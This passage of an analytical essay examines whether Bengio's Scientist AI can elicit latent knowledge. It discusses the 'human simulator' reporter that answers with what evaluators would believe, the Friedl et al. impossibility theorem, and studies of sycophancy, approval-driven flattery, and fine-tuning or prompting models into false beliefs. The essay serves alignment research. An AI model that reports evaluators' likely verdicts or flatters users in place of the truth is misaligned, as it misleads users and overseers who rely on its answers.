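The obvious remedy is to ask. The developers add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

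- The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* takes the forecast footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

People labelled all the training cases correctly, so both reporters get a perfect score, and the score doesn't determine which one the developers get. When a thief puts up a picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. If people had mislabelled some of the training cases, the human simulator would have scored better than the direct translator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

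### Two readings of factual syntax

Scientist AI has no separate reporter, but statements in its factual syntax can be ambiguous in the same way. The probability it gives for "The water relieves gout" could be the probability that the water does relieve gout (the *truth reading*) or the probability that a careful person who investigated would conclude that it does (the *verdict reading*).

Suppose the hotel secretly adds a gout drug to the spring. Visitors recover, an honest doctor runs a trial with good results, and careful people conclude that the natural water relieves gout. The training data also contain the hotel's orders from a drug wholesaler and complaints from guests about side effects, which began in the week of the first delivery. Nobody has compared these records, but a sufficiently good Predictor might.

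| Claim in factual syntax | Verified record in the data? | Truth reading | Verdict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 × 28 = 9,716 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The thermometer at the spring read 31°C at noon | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The Earth is flat | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The spring's natural water relieves gout | No | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Only the last row separates the readings, and it has no verified record because the people who build the pipeline accept a record as verified only after it passes a check that convinces careful people. The verdict reading therefore fits every correct verified record. Even a program output that nobody expected would refute only the reading "what people would guess", not "what people would conclude after running the program".

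The communication acts may favour the verdict reading, because people write what they believe. Suppose careful people judge 950 of 1,000 claims correctly, someone has written one statement for or against each claim, and 90% of the statements agree with the careful verdict. A network that uses the verdicts can predict which side each writer took with 90% accuracy, and needs an average of 0.47 bits to encode each statement. A network that uses only the truth is right 86% of the time and needs 0.58 bits. Over 1,000 statements, using the variable named "X" for the verdict rather than the truth saves about 115 bits, which is a large advantage.

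That calculation gives the network only one variable. The rule that includes X among the causes of "A wrote X" also lets the Explainer add other causes, such as "careful people believe X". Belief would then have its own variable, and X could keep its ordinary meaning and be one of the causes of that belief. But the rule only requires X to be included, so this solution depends on whether the Explainer learns to propose the belief variable.

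### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables connected by arrows that show what influences what. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions by the AI system, and one is the score that training tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the system knows the variable's value when it decides.

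Their main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question and a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its decision is the answer it gives. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the system may be able to infer whether the sun was shining. But the developers have no measurement of sunshine and can't reward an answer for being right about it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

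Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. They prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, so rewarding true answers might seem enough to produce honesty.

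The difficulty is that the rewards come from an evaluator, who can only compare an answer with its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues define an *evaluation simulator* as a system that answers with the evaluator's best guess. This is the human simulator in a more general form, since the evaluator could also be a machine. They prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. (This holds under some technical conditions, one of which is that the answer affects nothing except the score.)
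- Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof of the impossibility result with a flawless evaluator uses two goals, "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer". As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers are best for both goals, so a system that pursues the second gets a perfect score. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce such a system, which will be wrong when the evaluator is wrong.

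Friedl and colleagues define a strategy as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem therefore gives no probability. It is compatible with a strategy that produces an honest system 999 times out of 1,000, and with one that never does. It rules out certainty of an honest system when developers train only on behaviour and have no further grounds for favouring one optimal system over another. If developers could show that their method favours honest systems, the method would no longer be indifferent in this sense.

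### Whether Scientist AI meets the premises

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI, citing the 2025 proposal. They don't work through that design, and Bengio and his colleagues later published the far more detailed 2026 version, so we have to check the premises one at a time.

The pipeline that decides which records count as verified is the closest thing the Predictor has to an evaluator, since no one will grade its answers to factual queries. If a claim X has no verified record, its truth, like the sunshine, may influence the data, but the training signal can't depend on it directly.

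The training objective does depend only on behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define it as a function of the Predictor's answers, so two networks that answer every query alike get the same score, whatever happens inside them. But the objective covers far more behaviour than the weather reporter's score does, including answers to queries that nobody can check. Those answers have to be consistent with the rest.

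The designers' best reply is that their training isn't indifferent, because its objective has a single minimum, at the exact posterior. A Predictor that answered the drug-in-the-spring question with 0.95 when the posterior was 0.05 would get a worse score, so the impossibility result wouldn't apply.

This reply assumes that the posterior has the truth reading. In the 2026 paper, a variable equals 1 when the statement that names it is true, so the definition allows only one reading. A training program, however, has only strings, records and a prior. If the records fit both readings about equally well, the prior determines which one the posterior has. A single minimum guarantees that training has one target, but in that target the probability assigned to "The water relieves gout" could still be the probability that people would call the statement true.

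Another difference is that Friedl and colleagues consider systems that assert one value, such as "The sun is shining", while the Predictor gives probabilities. Probabilities can be scored with *proper scoring rules*, under which forecasters expect the best score if they report the probability they really hold. One such rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If you think rain is 70% likely, you expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.25 for saying 0.9. But if nobody ever finds out whether X is true, the forecast can't be scored against the outcome. If it is scored against a verdict instead, the best forecast is the probability that X will be judged true.

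The other theorem applies when the system can predict errors in the pipeline. Suppose ten verified records are wrong in a way that follows from a known habit of the people who check them. If a Predictor with the truth reading gives each of these records a probability of 1%, its penalty is 6.6 bits per record, or 66 in total. A Predictor with the verdict reading can predict the errors, so its penalty is almost zero. The designers expect errors to be rare, but the errors also have to be hard to predict.

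### What ties the words to the water

The designers expect the truth reading mainly because of what they call *semantic anchoring*. They argue that the Predictor will learn the meaning of a factual statement from everything the statement helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, logical consequences, and claims by people in many places and periods. The same words name the latent variable and appear in the records of what people said, so the most compact solution is a single shared representation. A hidden meaning different from the ordinary one would take extra bits to describe, and it would have to explain the data well enough to make up for them.

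This is a good argument against arbitrary meanings. "The water relieves gout, except in texts written after 2027" contains an exception that explains nothing. But the verdict reading isn't arbitrary, because a careful person who accepts a sentence also accepts its paraphrase, its French translation and its obvious consequences. People's verdicts are therefore consistent with one another in nearly the same way as facts are.

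Christiano and colleagues considered a similar argument for the vault. A human simulator needs an entire model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to locate a few concepts in the predictor's calculations, so a penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator. Their counterexample is a predictor with a large and unfamiliar model of the world. If it represents a room as atoms or fields, the translator needs a complicated function to count the people in it, and that function grows as the predictor's model becomes more elaborate. The human simulator stays the same size, because its complexity depends only on how people think. They acknowledge that the physics example isn't very realistic, but suspect that other mismatches could have the same effect.

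Scientist AI has an advantage here because its latent variables are named in ordinary language from the start, and the Explainer has to state its proposals in that language. The plan is not to train an inscrutable predictor and add a translator afterwards. However, the network has to learn a detailed model of human speakers anyway, and that model accounts for most of the complexity of a human simulator. Once the network has learned it, interpreting a statement in factual syntax as "people would call this true" may take few extra bits.

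Verified records that would have surprised people can make the truth reading more probable than the verdict reading. Suppose the truth reading takes 200 more bits to specify, but gives each of these records a probability of 0.9, while the verdict reading gives it 0.1. Each record then favors the truth reading by about 3.2 bits, so 64 of them would make up the difference. A large collection of program outputs could easily contain thousands of such records.

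But these records would count against only one version of the verdict reading. Christiano and colleagues run into this problem repeatedly. They imagine a person who secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the footage correctly. A simulator of ordinary viewers would get that label wrong, but a simulator of a viewer who thinks of every trick the tamperer could have used would still get a perfect score. If AI assistants teach the tamperer new science, a simulator of the best-informed person those assistants can produce would also get a perfect score.

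Each step makes the simulator less harmful, because better-informed people are wrong less often. In mathematics, "X has a valid proof" and "a good proof checker would accept a proof of X" are almost always either both true or both false. For the vault, people would still miss the tricks that nobody can detect, which were the owners' original worry.

### Knowing English and answering in it

Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume the conclusion they need. Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor will have *semantic coverage*, meaning that it doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data justify doing so by deduction. Any remaining doubt about the meaning should show up as uncertainty in the answer.

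They rely partly on the Predictor being about as good with language as an LLM. They also appeal to semantic anchoring because, they add, competence with language doesn't guarantee that a latent variable refers to what its name describes. This caution is justified. A network that predicts text well surely represents the fact that English speakers who say "The water relieves gout" are talking about the water. The bad reporter in the vault also belongs to a system that represents what the question means. But representing what people mean by a sentence doesn't determine which internal quantity training will attach to that sentence when the network has to answer.

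Semantic coverage could still protect users if the Predictor gave some weight to each reading. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when a statement about harm has several interpretations, the probability moves away from 0 and 1, and the guardrail will probably reject the request. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. The truth reading gives an action a probability of 0.30, while the verdict reading gives it 0.001 because nobody would ever trace the harm to its cause. If both readings have equal weight, the answer is 0.15 and the guardrail blocks the action. If the truth reading has a weight of only 1%, the answer is 0.004 and the action goes ahead. The truth reading needs a weight of about 3% for the guardrail to block the action.

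It isn't obvious where that weight would come from. A system can learn that "bank" is ambiguous because people use the word in two ways. Nobody writes "The water relieves gout" to mean that careful people would conclude it does, so nothing in the texts would lead the system to treat the sentence as ambiguous. If training attached the verdict reading to factual syntax, the Predictor's answers might show no uncertainty.

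### Whether confident answers are safe to trust

Bengio argues that an incomplete solution to ELK is enough for safety, and the title of his talk makes clear that he doesn't claim a complete one. The Predictor in effect sorts statements into true (probability close to 1), false (probability close to 0) and unknown. Its verified training examples are statements that people have established, mostly by deduction. In the worst case, he says, it generalizes narrowly and outputs only what humans would say can be deduced. It would then leave out some of what it has learned, but its confident answers would still be right.

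This worst case is itself a human simulator, though of a person who speaks only when she has a proof. Her only errors are omissions, so copying her is harmless. The owner of the vault, however, sees a diamond in the footage and concludes with great confidence that it is there, so a simulator of her verdicts would be confident and wrong. Bengio's argument therefore works where people are either right or aware that they don't know, as they usually are about formal proofs, but not where something can fool them.

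The 2026 paper has a formal version of the argument, called *epistemic caution*. For a chosen margin ρ, the Predictor fails on a query if it is highly confident and the posterior isn't:

$$Q > 1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n < 1 - \rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n > \rho$$

Here Q is the Predictor's answer and $P_n$ is the exact posterior probability given all n training records. With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or less than 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. Bengio and colleagues prove that these failures become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof takes only three lines because every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2, and they have already assumed that errors of any fixed size become rare for the queries users will actually make.

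The result compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the world. If "X is true" means "people would call X true" in the posterior, a Predictor that gives 0.95 to "The spring's natural water relieves gout" is as cautious as the definition requires. The guarantee also limits only the share of queries that go wrong. If one in 100,000 of the actions a guardrail reviews is dangerous, the Predictor could be overconfident about every dangerous action and still be fine on 99.999% of its queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such rare queries may remain after any finite amount of training, and they suggest wider safety margins for critical uses.

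Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio extends the argument to them by asking about probabilities instead. "This action will cause harm" is uncertain, but "the posterior probability that this action will cause harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is definitely true or false, given the prior and the data. With enough computation, a system could in principle deduce which. But the second statement contains the first, so "harm" still means whatever it meant there.

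### What the designers leave unsolved

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved ELK. The Explainer's statements can bring out whatever the system can put into words, and reasons that don't support a conclusion will clash with the Predictor's probabilities. But the network could also contain information that never appears in a statement. They write that such knowledge doesn't violate epistemic caution, which restricts only the answers. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of his programme might be hardest, he said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but can't completely rule it out.

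Bengio and colleagues also argue that drift is dangerous only if it produces many errors that all help the same harmful plan. In one of their examples, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 people, which would require the guardrail to misjudge about 100 messages to each person. If 1% of possible Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

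Independence is what a change of meaning would destroy. If factual syntax has the verdict reading, a single cause makes the Predictor underestimate every harm that careful people would overlook. Should there be a 1% chance that training produces the verdict reading, there is also a 1% chance of getting all of those errors together. Bengio and colleagues reply that training contains no signal that rewards drift for the harm it does, and that a Predictor which drifted towards harm would run into trouble with paraphrases, entailments and contradictions. But the verdict reading doesn't need a reward for harm, because predicting what people write may be enough to favour it, and people's verdicts mostly respect paraphrase and entailment. (A guardrail with the verdict reading would still block the many actions that careful people would recognize as harmful.)

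### Testing for the difference

Bengio and colleagues propose other *minimal pairs* for testing the meaning of factual syntax, besides a claim and someone's assertion of it. The two queries in a pair differ in one respect, so answers that wrongly differ or are wrongly similar reveal a problem. Each test would catch some failures, but a Predictor with the verdict reading could pass most of the tests.

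| Proposed test | Example | Result with the verdict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Factual syntax against communication act | "The Earth is flat" and "The Flat Earth Society said that the Earth is flat" | Passes, since careful people reject the claim and know who makes it |
| Paraphrase and translation | "The water relieves gout" and "L'eau soulage la goutte" | Passes |
| Entailment and contradiction | "The water relieves gout and arthritis" can't be more probable than "The water relieves gout" | Passes unless careful people reason inconsistently |
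| New domains | Factual queries on subjects that appear mostly as communication acts | Passes wherever the testers' own answers come from careful people |

The tests would certainly expose a cruder failure, in which factual syntax comes to mean "someone has said so". In his talk, Bengio suggested checking that the meanings match a normal LLM's answers. This would also catch nonsense, and an LLM's answers are reasonably reliable on whether two sentences are synonyms. They are unreliable on whether the water works when people have been fooled, because an LLM tends to repeat what people say. On those questions, a Predictor's answers would match the LLM's if it had the verdict reading, but not if it had the truth reading.

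A more demanding minimal pair would use cases in which people are fooled and the testers know it. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them correct, and is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Testers could plant such a fault in a program and give the Predictor two queries: "This program always returns the correct total" and "An experienced engineer who reviewed this program would conclude that it always returns the correct total". A capable Predictor might answer 0.1 and 0.9 under the truth reading, but would answer 0.9 to both under the verdict reading. Passing would show that the Predictor can report a fault that reviewers would miss, but not that it would report one that the testers had missed too, since a simulator of the testers would also pass.

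Christiano and colleagues also considered comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. If it describes tampering only when the footage makes it obvious, and never in otherwise identical cases where the footage hides it, it is probably simulating a viewer. But they give a counterexample in which a bad reporter learns to look consistent too. Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the footage. Its answers would then vary enough to earn the reward but contain no more information about the diamond.

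Experiments on LLMs give some encouraging evidence on a related question, whether a model's stated probabilities match the beliefs reflected in its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models (2026)* inferred a model's underlying belief about an event from many of its responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace that estimate in predicting the model's other responses. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance. In weak models it did much worse, and the inferred beliefs were also much less related to the models' actions. So strong models usually state the probability that the rest of their behaviour reflects. But if a model relied on people's verdicts throughout, its stated probabilities would match its behaviour just as closely.

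*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get past human evaluators more directly. During training, it tells an LLM how good the oversight is, over a range of quality. In use, it asks the LLM to answer as it would under an ideal evaluator. An evaluator who is never fooled would always reach the true verdict, so the truth reading and the verdict reading would coincide. But the model has to extrapolate from the evaluators it trained with to one that nobody has, and it could instead answer as it would under the best evaluator people know how to build.

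## Where speakers' errors end up in each design

Cracking your knuckles almost certainly doesn't give you arthritis, though many people believe it does. In *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis* (2011), deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano examined the hand X-rays of 215 people and found osteoarthritis in about 18% of those who cracked their knuckles and 22% of those who didn't. But parents have warned their children about it for generations, so any large collection of human text contains the warning many times. How an AI system handles that warning depends on how its developers train it.

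### Imitation repeats the belief on cue

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat popular falsehoods, using 817 questions such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person answered 94% truthfully. Within a family of models, the largest were usually the least truthful. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so they had evidently learned the myths as well as the facts.

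Those models are now obsolete, and today's leading chatbots generally answer that cracking your knuckles is harmless. The belief that it causes arthritis is an easy case because so many websites debunk it, and an imitator can answer correctly by writing like the people who run those websites. But it still has to represent the myth. If a story reads "Stop that, said her grandmother, or you'll get", then "arthritis" is an excellent prediction, and a model that didn't make it would be a worse imitator.

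An imitator also has a reason to keep track of which statements are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that falsehoods tend to appear together. They used news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each mentioned event had happened. Among the mentions that the annotators were certain about, 2.1% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but they were both false 0.09% of the time. Finding one false mention therefore raises the probability that another in the same article is false from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

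To see what a network does with such a pattern, the researchers trained small transformers on artificial sequences of two subjects and two attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that can tell from "Paris" that it is reading a truthful sequence will predict "British" with more confidence. If there are very many possible attributes, this saves the network

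$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on the second attribute, which comes to 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. The networks first memorized which attribute went with which subject. Much later in training, they developed a direction in their internal activity that separated true sequences from false ones.

The simplified network that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically stores an attribute for each subject and subtracts what it reads from what it has stored. When the two match, they largely cancel. A later step rescales all internal signals to the same size, which amplifies whatever is left and makes the next prediction more confident. When they don't match, the remainder outweighs the signal and the next prediction is less confident.

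In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that most often goes with a subject in the training data. Similarly, the researchers describe what large pretrained models encode as consistency with the majority of training examples. If most texts about knuckles mention arthritis, the myth that cracking them causes it may well be classed as true. An article that called knuckle cracking harmless would then look unreliable.

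*Truth in Contrast* (2026) tries to get a judgement of truth from an imitation model without training it further. It scores a statement by comparing the probability the model gives it after the words "The following statement is factually true:" with the probability after the same words with "false" in place of "true". It uses five such pairs of prefaces in English and five in French. The comparison removes much of the effect of wording. Suppose the model gives "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" a probability of 2 in a billion after the "true" preface and 4 in a billion after the "false" one. A clumsier version of the claim might be a million times less probable after both, but the ratio would still be one half.

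However, the ratio describes what people write after such prefaces. Lists of popular myths introduce sentences as false, and many include the one about knuckles, so it should get a low score. A myth that nobody has debunked won't be on any list, so its score will depend mostly on how often people present it as a fact.

### Approval turns evaluators' errors into flattery

If most of the people who rate a chatbot's responses believe the warning about knuckles, training on their ratings favours repeating it to everyone. If they disagree, the chatbot can get better ratings by telling each user what she seems to believe already. Suppose half of the users believe the warning, and each approves of the answer that matches her belief. Always telling the truth pleases half of them, and so does always repeating the myth. A chatbot that guesses each user's opinion from the way she asks, and is right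 80% of the time, pleases 80% of them.

This is sycophancy, and raters do reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which of two responses people preferred. The paper also tested a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to predict people's ratings, on 266 misconceptions that a user states as fact. The model scored a response that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with a helpful explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the model still scored the response that agreed with the user higher almost half the time.

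Newer chatbots are sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) tested 11 models by asking them for advice on personal conflicts. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even in some cases where the user had deceived somebody. In the paper's experiments, participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, so asking users for more ratings would probably make the problem worse.

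That study is about approval of people's conduct, whereas *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured agreement with false statements. It used 504 mathematical problems, altered so that each asked for a proof of something untrue. GPT-5, the least sycophantic model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Models have improved a great deal at mathematics since then, but the result is striking because a model can check a mathematical claim for itself, whereas it can't X-ray a speaker's hands to check a claim about them.

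A sycophantic chatbot can correctly represent both the facts about knuckles and the user's mistake, and still give her the answer she wants. Teaching it more about joints wouldn't help, because the error is in the ratings.

### Labels help when somebody has checked the sources

Chatbots can also confuse what somebody believes with what is true. Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions for *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025). In one type of question, a user states a belief and then asks whether she holds it, so the correct answer is yes. GPT-4o got 98% of these questions right when the belief was true but only 64% when it was false, often because it corrected the belief instead of reporting it. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14%. The models did better when the false belief belonged to someone other than the user.

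Scientist AI's designers rewrite raw text as records of who said what. This step, called contextualization, should make this confusion less likely, and its labels could let a network learn which sources are reliable. Several experiments have tested similar labels in ordinary next-token training, without the rest of the design.

*Implicit Meta-learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) reports one of the clearest experiments on whether language models learn more from reliable sources. The researchers invented aliases for famous people and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on definitions saying whom each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. One random string of characters marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that didn't. The researchers then trained the model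 on new definitions with the same two strings, but without any questions. When tested on the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions carried the first string, which suggests it had learned more from text resembling definitions that had matched the answers before. The effect was stronger in larger models.

Berglund and colleagues found something similar in *Taken Out of Context* (2023). They invented two news outlets that gave conflicting descriptions of how certain chatbots behave. After training on examples in which one outlet was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, the model followed the more reliable outlet on new chatbots in about 90% of cases. When the outlets were equally reliable, it had little preference.

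In both experiments, the network learned which sources to trust because the training data contained answers to compare them against. Verified records are supposed to serve the same purpose in Scientist AI. The answers covered the same kind of subject as the later test, so the experiments don't show whether trust learned from mathematics would carry over to medicine or politics.

Real source labels can help even without such answers. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text for most of training, then removed the addresses for the last part. They tried this on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and a model with 1.6 billion matched an ordinary one on standard tests after training on a third less data. Adding "wikipedia.org" to the prompt also made harmful text less likely, and adding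 the made-up address "factquizmaster.com" improved answers to common-knowledge questions.

Since no such website exists, the model must have guessed its contents from its name. The model is still imitating people, but it has a better source to imitate. This works well for the myth about cracking knuckles, which parents' forums repeat but medical websites reject. It would not have worked in the 1970s for the belief that stress causes stomach ulcers. Doctors held that belief as firmly as anyone, so a model that had learned to write like the best medical sources would have repeated it.

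### What false text does to a model

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) tested how deeply language models absorb a falsehood when the labels are missing or wrong. The researchers generated many documents that all took some false statement for granted and fine-tuned models on them. They then looked for signs of real belief: whether a model used the statement in rough estimates several steps removed from it, whether it kept affirming the statement when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for genuine knowledge.

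For many plausible falsehoods, the answer to all three was yes. Models absorbed falsehoods less deeply when the claims contradicted basic knowledge of the world, and often abandoned those claims under pressure. This fits what Bengio says about coherence, and ordinary next-token training already produces some of it. But coherence protects mainly against claims that conflict with a lot of other knowledge. The claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis conflicts with almost nothing, since joints do wear out, cracking sounds unhealthy, and most people have never seen a study of it.

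*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) goes further by teaching models to believe whatever appears inside a particular tag in the prompt. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to treat false statements in the tag as true and not to mention where they had read them. They then tested the models on 50 statements from other sources, including 25 claims that annotators had marked as refuted by Wikipedia. Models from three families came to believe between 74% and 100% of the 50 statements, depending on the model and the test.

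When asked directly, one series of models accepted about 16% of the outside statements after training on 100 statements and about 60% after training on 4,000. The models also accepted false statements when the tag contained a news article or a policy document, although the tag had contained only single sentences in training.

Scientist AI's factual syntax also marks statements as true, and the Predictor must learn what the marking means from a limited number of subjects and apply it to all others. These results suggest that networks can learn such a rule from a few thousand examples and extend it to new subjects and formats. They also show that if a false statement, such as the one about knuckles, were marked as fact, a network that had learned this rule would treat it as true.

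### Explicit Bayesian answering has three places for an error

In posterior-predictive answering, the system can assign a low probability to the warning about knuckles even if a thousand people repeat it. It records their statements as communication acts and treats the truth of the warning as a latent variable. An error can still reach the answer through the estimated reliability of the speakers, the prior, or a mistake in sorting the records.

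The first kind of error concerns how reliable speakers are. Parents give a lot of health advice that anyone can check, such as that touching a hot stove will burn you. Suppose the system finds that 90% of such advice is correct and assumes the same of advice about knuckles. A single warning then multiplies the odds that knuckle cracking is harmful by nine. The 90% estimate may be accurate for stoves, but it is a mistake to apply it to knuckle cracking, because any harm would take forty years to appear and no parent would have the chance to notice it.

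A system that allows for this will treat the warnings as weak evidence, so its answer will stay close to the prior. That is better than false confidence, but priors can be wrong too. A prior that favours short theories may well give more probability to "repeated stress on a joint damages it" than to a list of which kinds of stress do and which don't. X-rays would correct such an error, but more statements of the same kind won't, as with other shared errors.

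The third way in is the most dangerous, because the formal design leaves no room for a false verified record. If someone files "knuckle cracking causes arthritis" as a verified fact, the posterior probability of that statement is exactly 1, whatever else the data contain:

$$P(K \mid K, \text{everything else}) = 1$$

Here K is the claim about knuckles, and the equation holds as long as K and the rest of the data can occur together. The X-ray study can't lower this number, so the system has to explain the study's result in some other way, perhaps by inferring that the effect is small and that 215 people were too few to reveal it.

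The damage then spreads to the people who were right. Suppose a doctor has an 80% chance of being careful, careful doctors are right 95% of the time and careless ones 50%. She writes that knuckle cracking is harmless. Because the system takes the opposite as certain, the probability that she is careful becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

If she contradicts a second false "fact", it drops to 0.04. Her statements on other subjects then count for much less, and her more credulous colleagues' statements count for more.

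The reverse mistake does much less harm. If someone files a measurement as a communication act, the system treats it as a laboratory's claim and gives it somewhat less weight than it should. If the laboratory is right 95% of the time, the measurement still multiplies the odds by 19. The designers' default of treating everything as a communication act is therefore sensible, although it leaves fewer verified records for judging the speakers.

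The rule becomes harder to follow when a claim looks like settled science. LawZero's plain-language account gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, since it can be derived from accurate sources. That claim is true, but in 1975 a careful builder of the same pipeline could have cited textbooks to classify "stress increases the risk of stomach ulcers" as factual too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that a first version might use language models to select the verified facts, keeping to statements that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was the plan for an early, rough system. Such a filter removes controversial errors but lets through errors that everyone shares.

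For errors in sorting, Bengio and colleagues recommend more uncertainty or more refusals to answer in safety-critical uses (Remark 3.27). Their data-quality checks, which would flag suspicious observations, should catch typing errors and faulty readings from broken instruments. A shared false belief is harder to catch because it agrees with nearly everything else in the data. In 1982, when most doctors believed that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, the checks would have flagged the correct observation that some do.

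A more basic remedy is to allow for errors in the verified records. Suppose the pipeline accepts as fact nearly every true claim it considers, but also one in a hundred of the false ones. Finding K among the verified records would then multiply the odds of K by about 100, which would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.99. If a large new study produced results a thousand times more probable when K is false, the probability would drop to 0.09. Under the strict rule, it would stay at 1. Bengio suggested something similar when he told 80,000 Hours that scientific observations might need their own syntax, because the data can be noisy and an experimenter might even have cheated. The system could then treat as certain only that somebody reported the observation.

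Most errors of this kind fall outside the designers' safety argument. LawZero says, in announcing its formal safety case, that the case does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A myth also doesn't count as an error if the exact posterior contains it too. Bengio and colleagues add that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. This hardly matters for the myth about knuckles, but a widespread false belief that some chemical is safe would affect every guardrail decision involving that chemical.

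### Experiments that treat truth as a hidden variable

No published experiment tests this whole design, but one tests part of it. Falet and colleagues attach a "veracity" variable to each step of a language model's reasoning. The variable represents whether the step is correct, and it is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. Mila, the Quebec AI institute where LawZero began, lists the work for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference.

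Suppose a model reasons that four bottles at $3 each cost $12, that a guest who pays with a $20 note gets $7 back, and that $7 is therefore her change. The right answer is $8. Each of the three steps can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Veracity Search looks for combinations that, together with the final answer, have a high probability under the language model. With $8 as the final answer, marking the first step true and the second false should score much better than marking all three true. Twenty steps have more than a million combinations, so the program searches for good ones instead of trying them all. Falet and colleagues then use the results as training labels for a second model, which judges the steps directly, without the search.

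They report that the search reliably finds errors in logic puzzles, school mathematics and common-sense questions, and that the second model is about as accurate on new problems. This shows that a network can learn to estimate the truth of unlabelled statements if they are connected to a known answer, such as the correct change in the example. The answers to the common-sense questions are less reliable, because paid volunteers chose which ones counted as correct. If the volunteers all believed the warning about knuckles, the search would mark any step denying it as false.

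Other researchers look for truth inside networks that already exist. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity while it processes a statement and outputs a probability that the statement is true. One can train a probe on statements with known answers, but Burns and colleagues found a way to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They completed each question once with "yes" and once with "no", and trained the probe to minimize

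$$\left[p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right]^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

where the two p's are the probe's outputs for the two versions. The first term penalizes a probe whose probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't add up to one, and the second penalizes indecision. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They stayed accurate even when the prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly.

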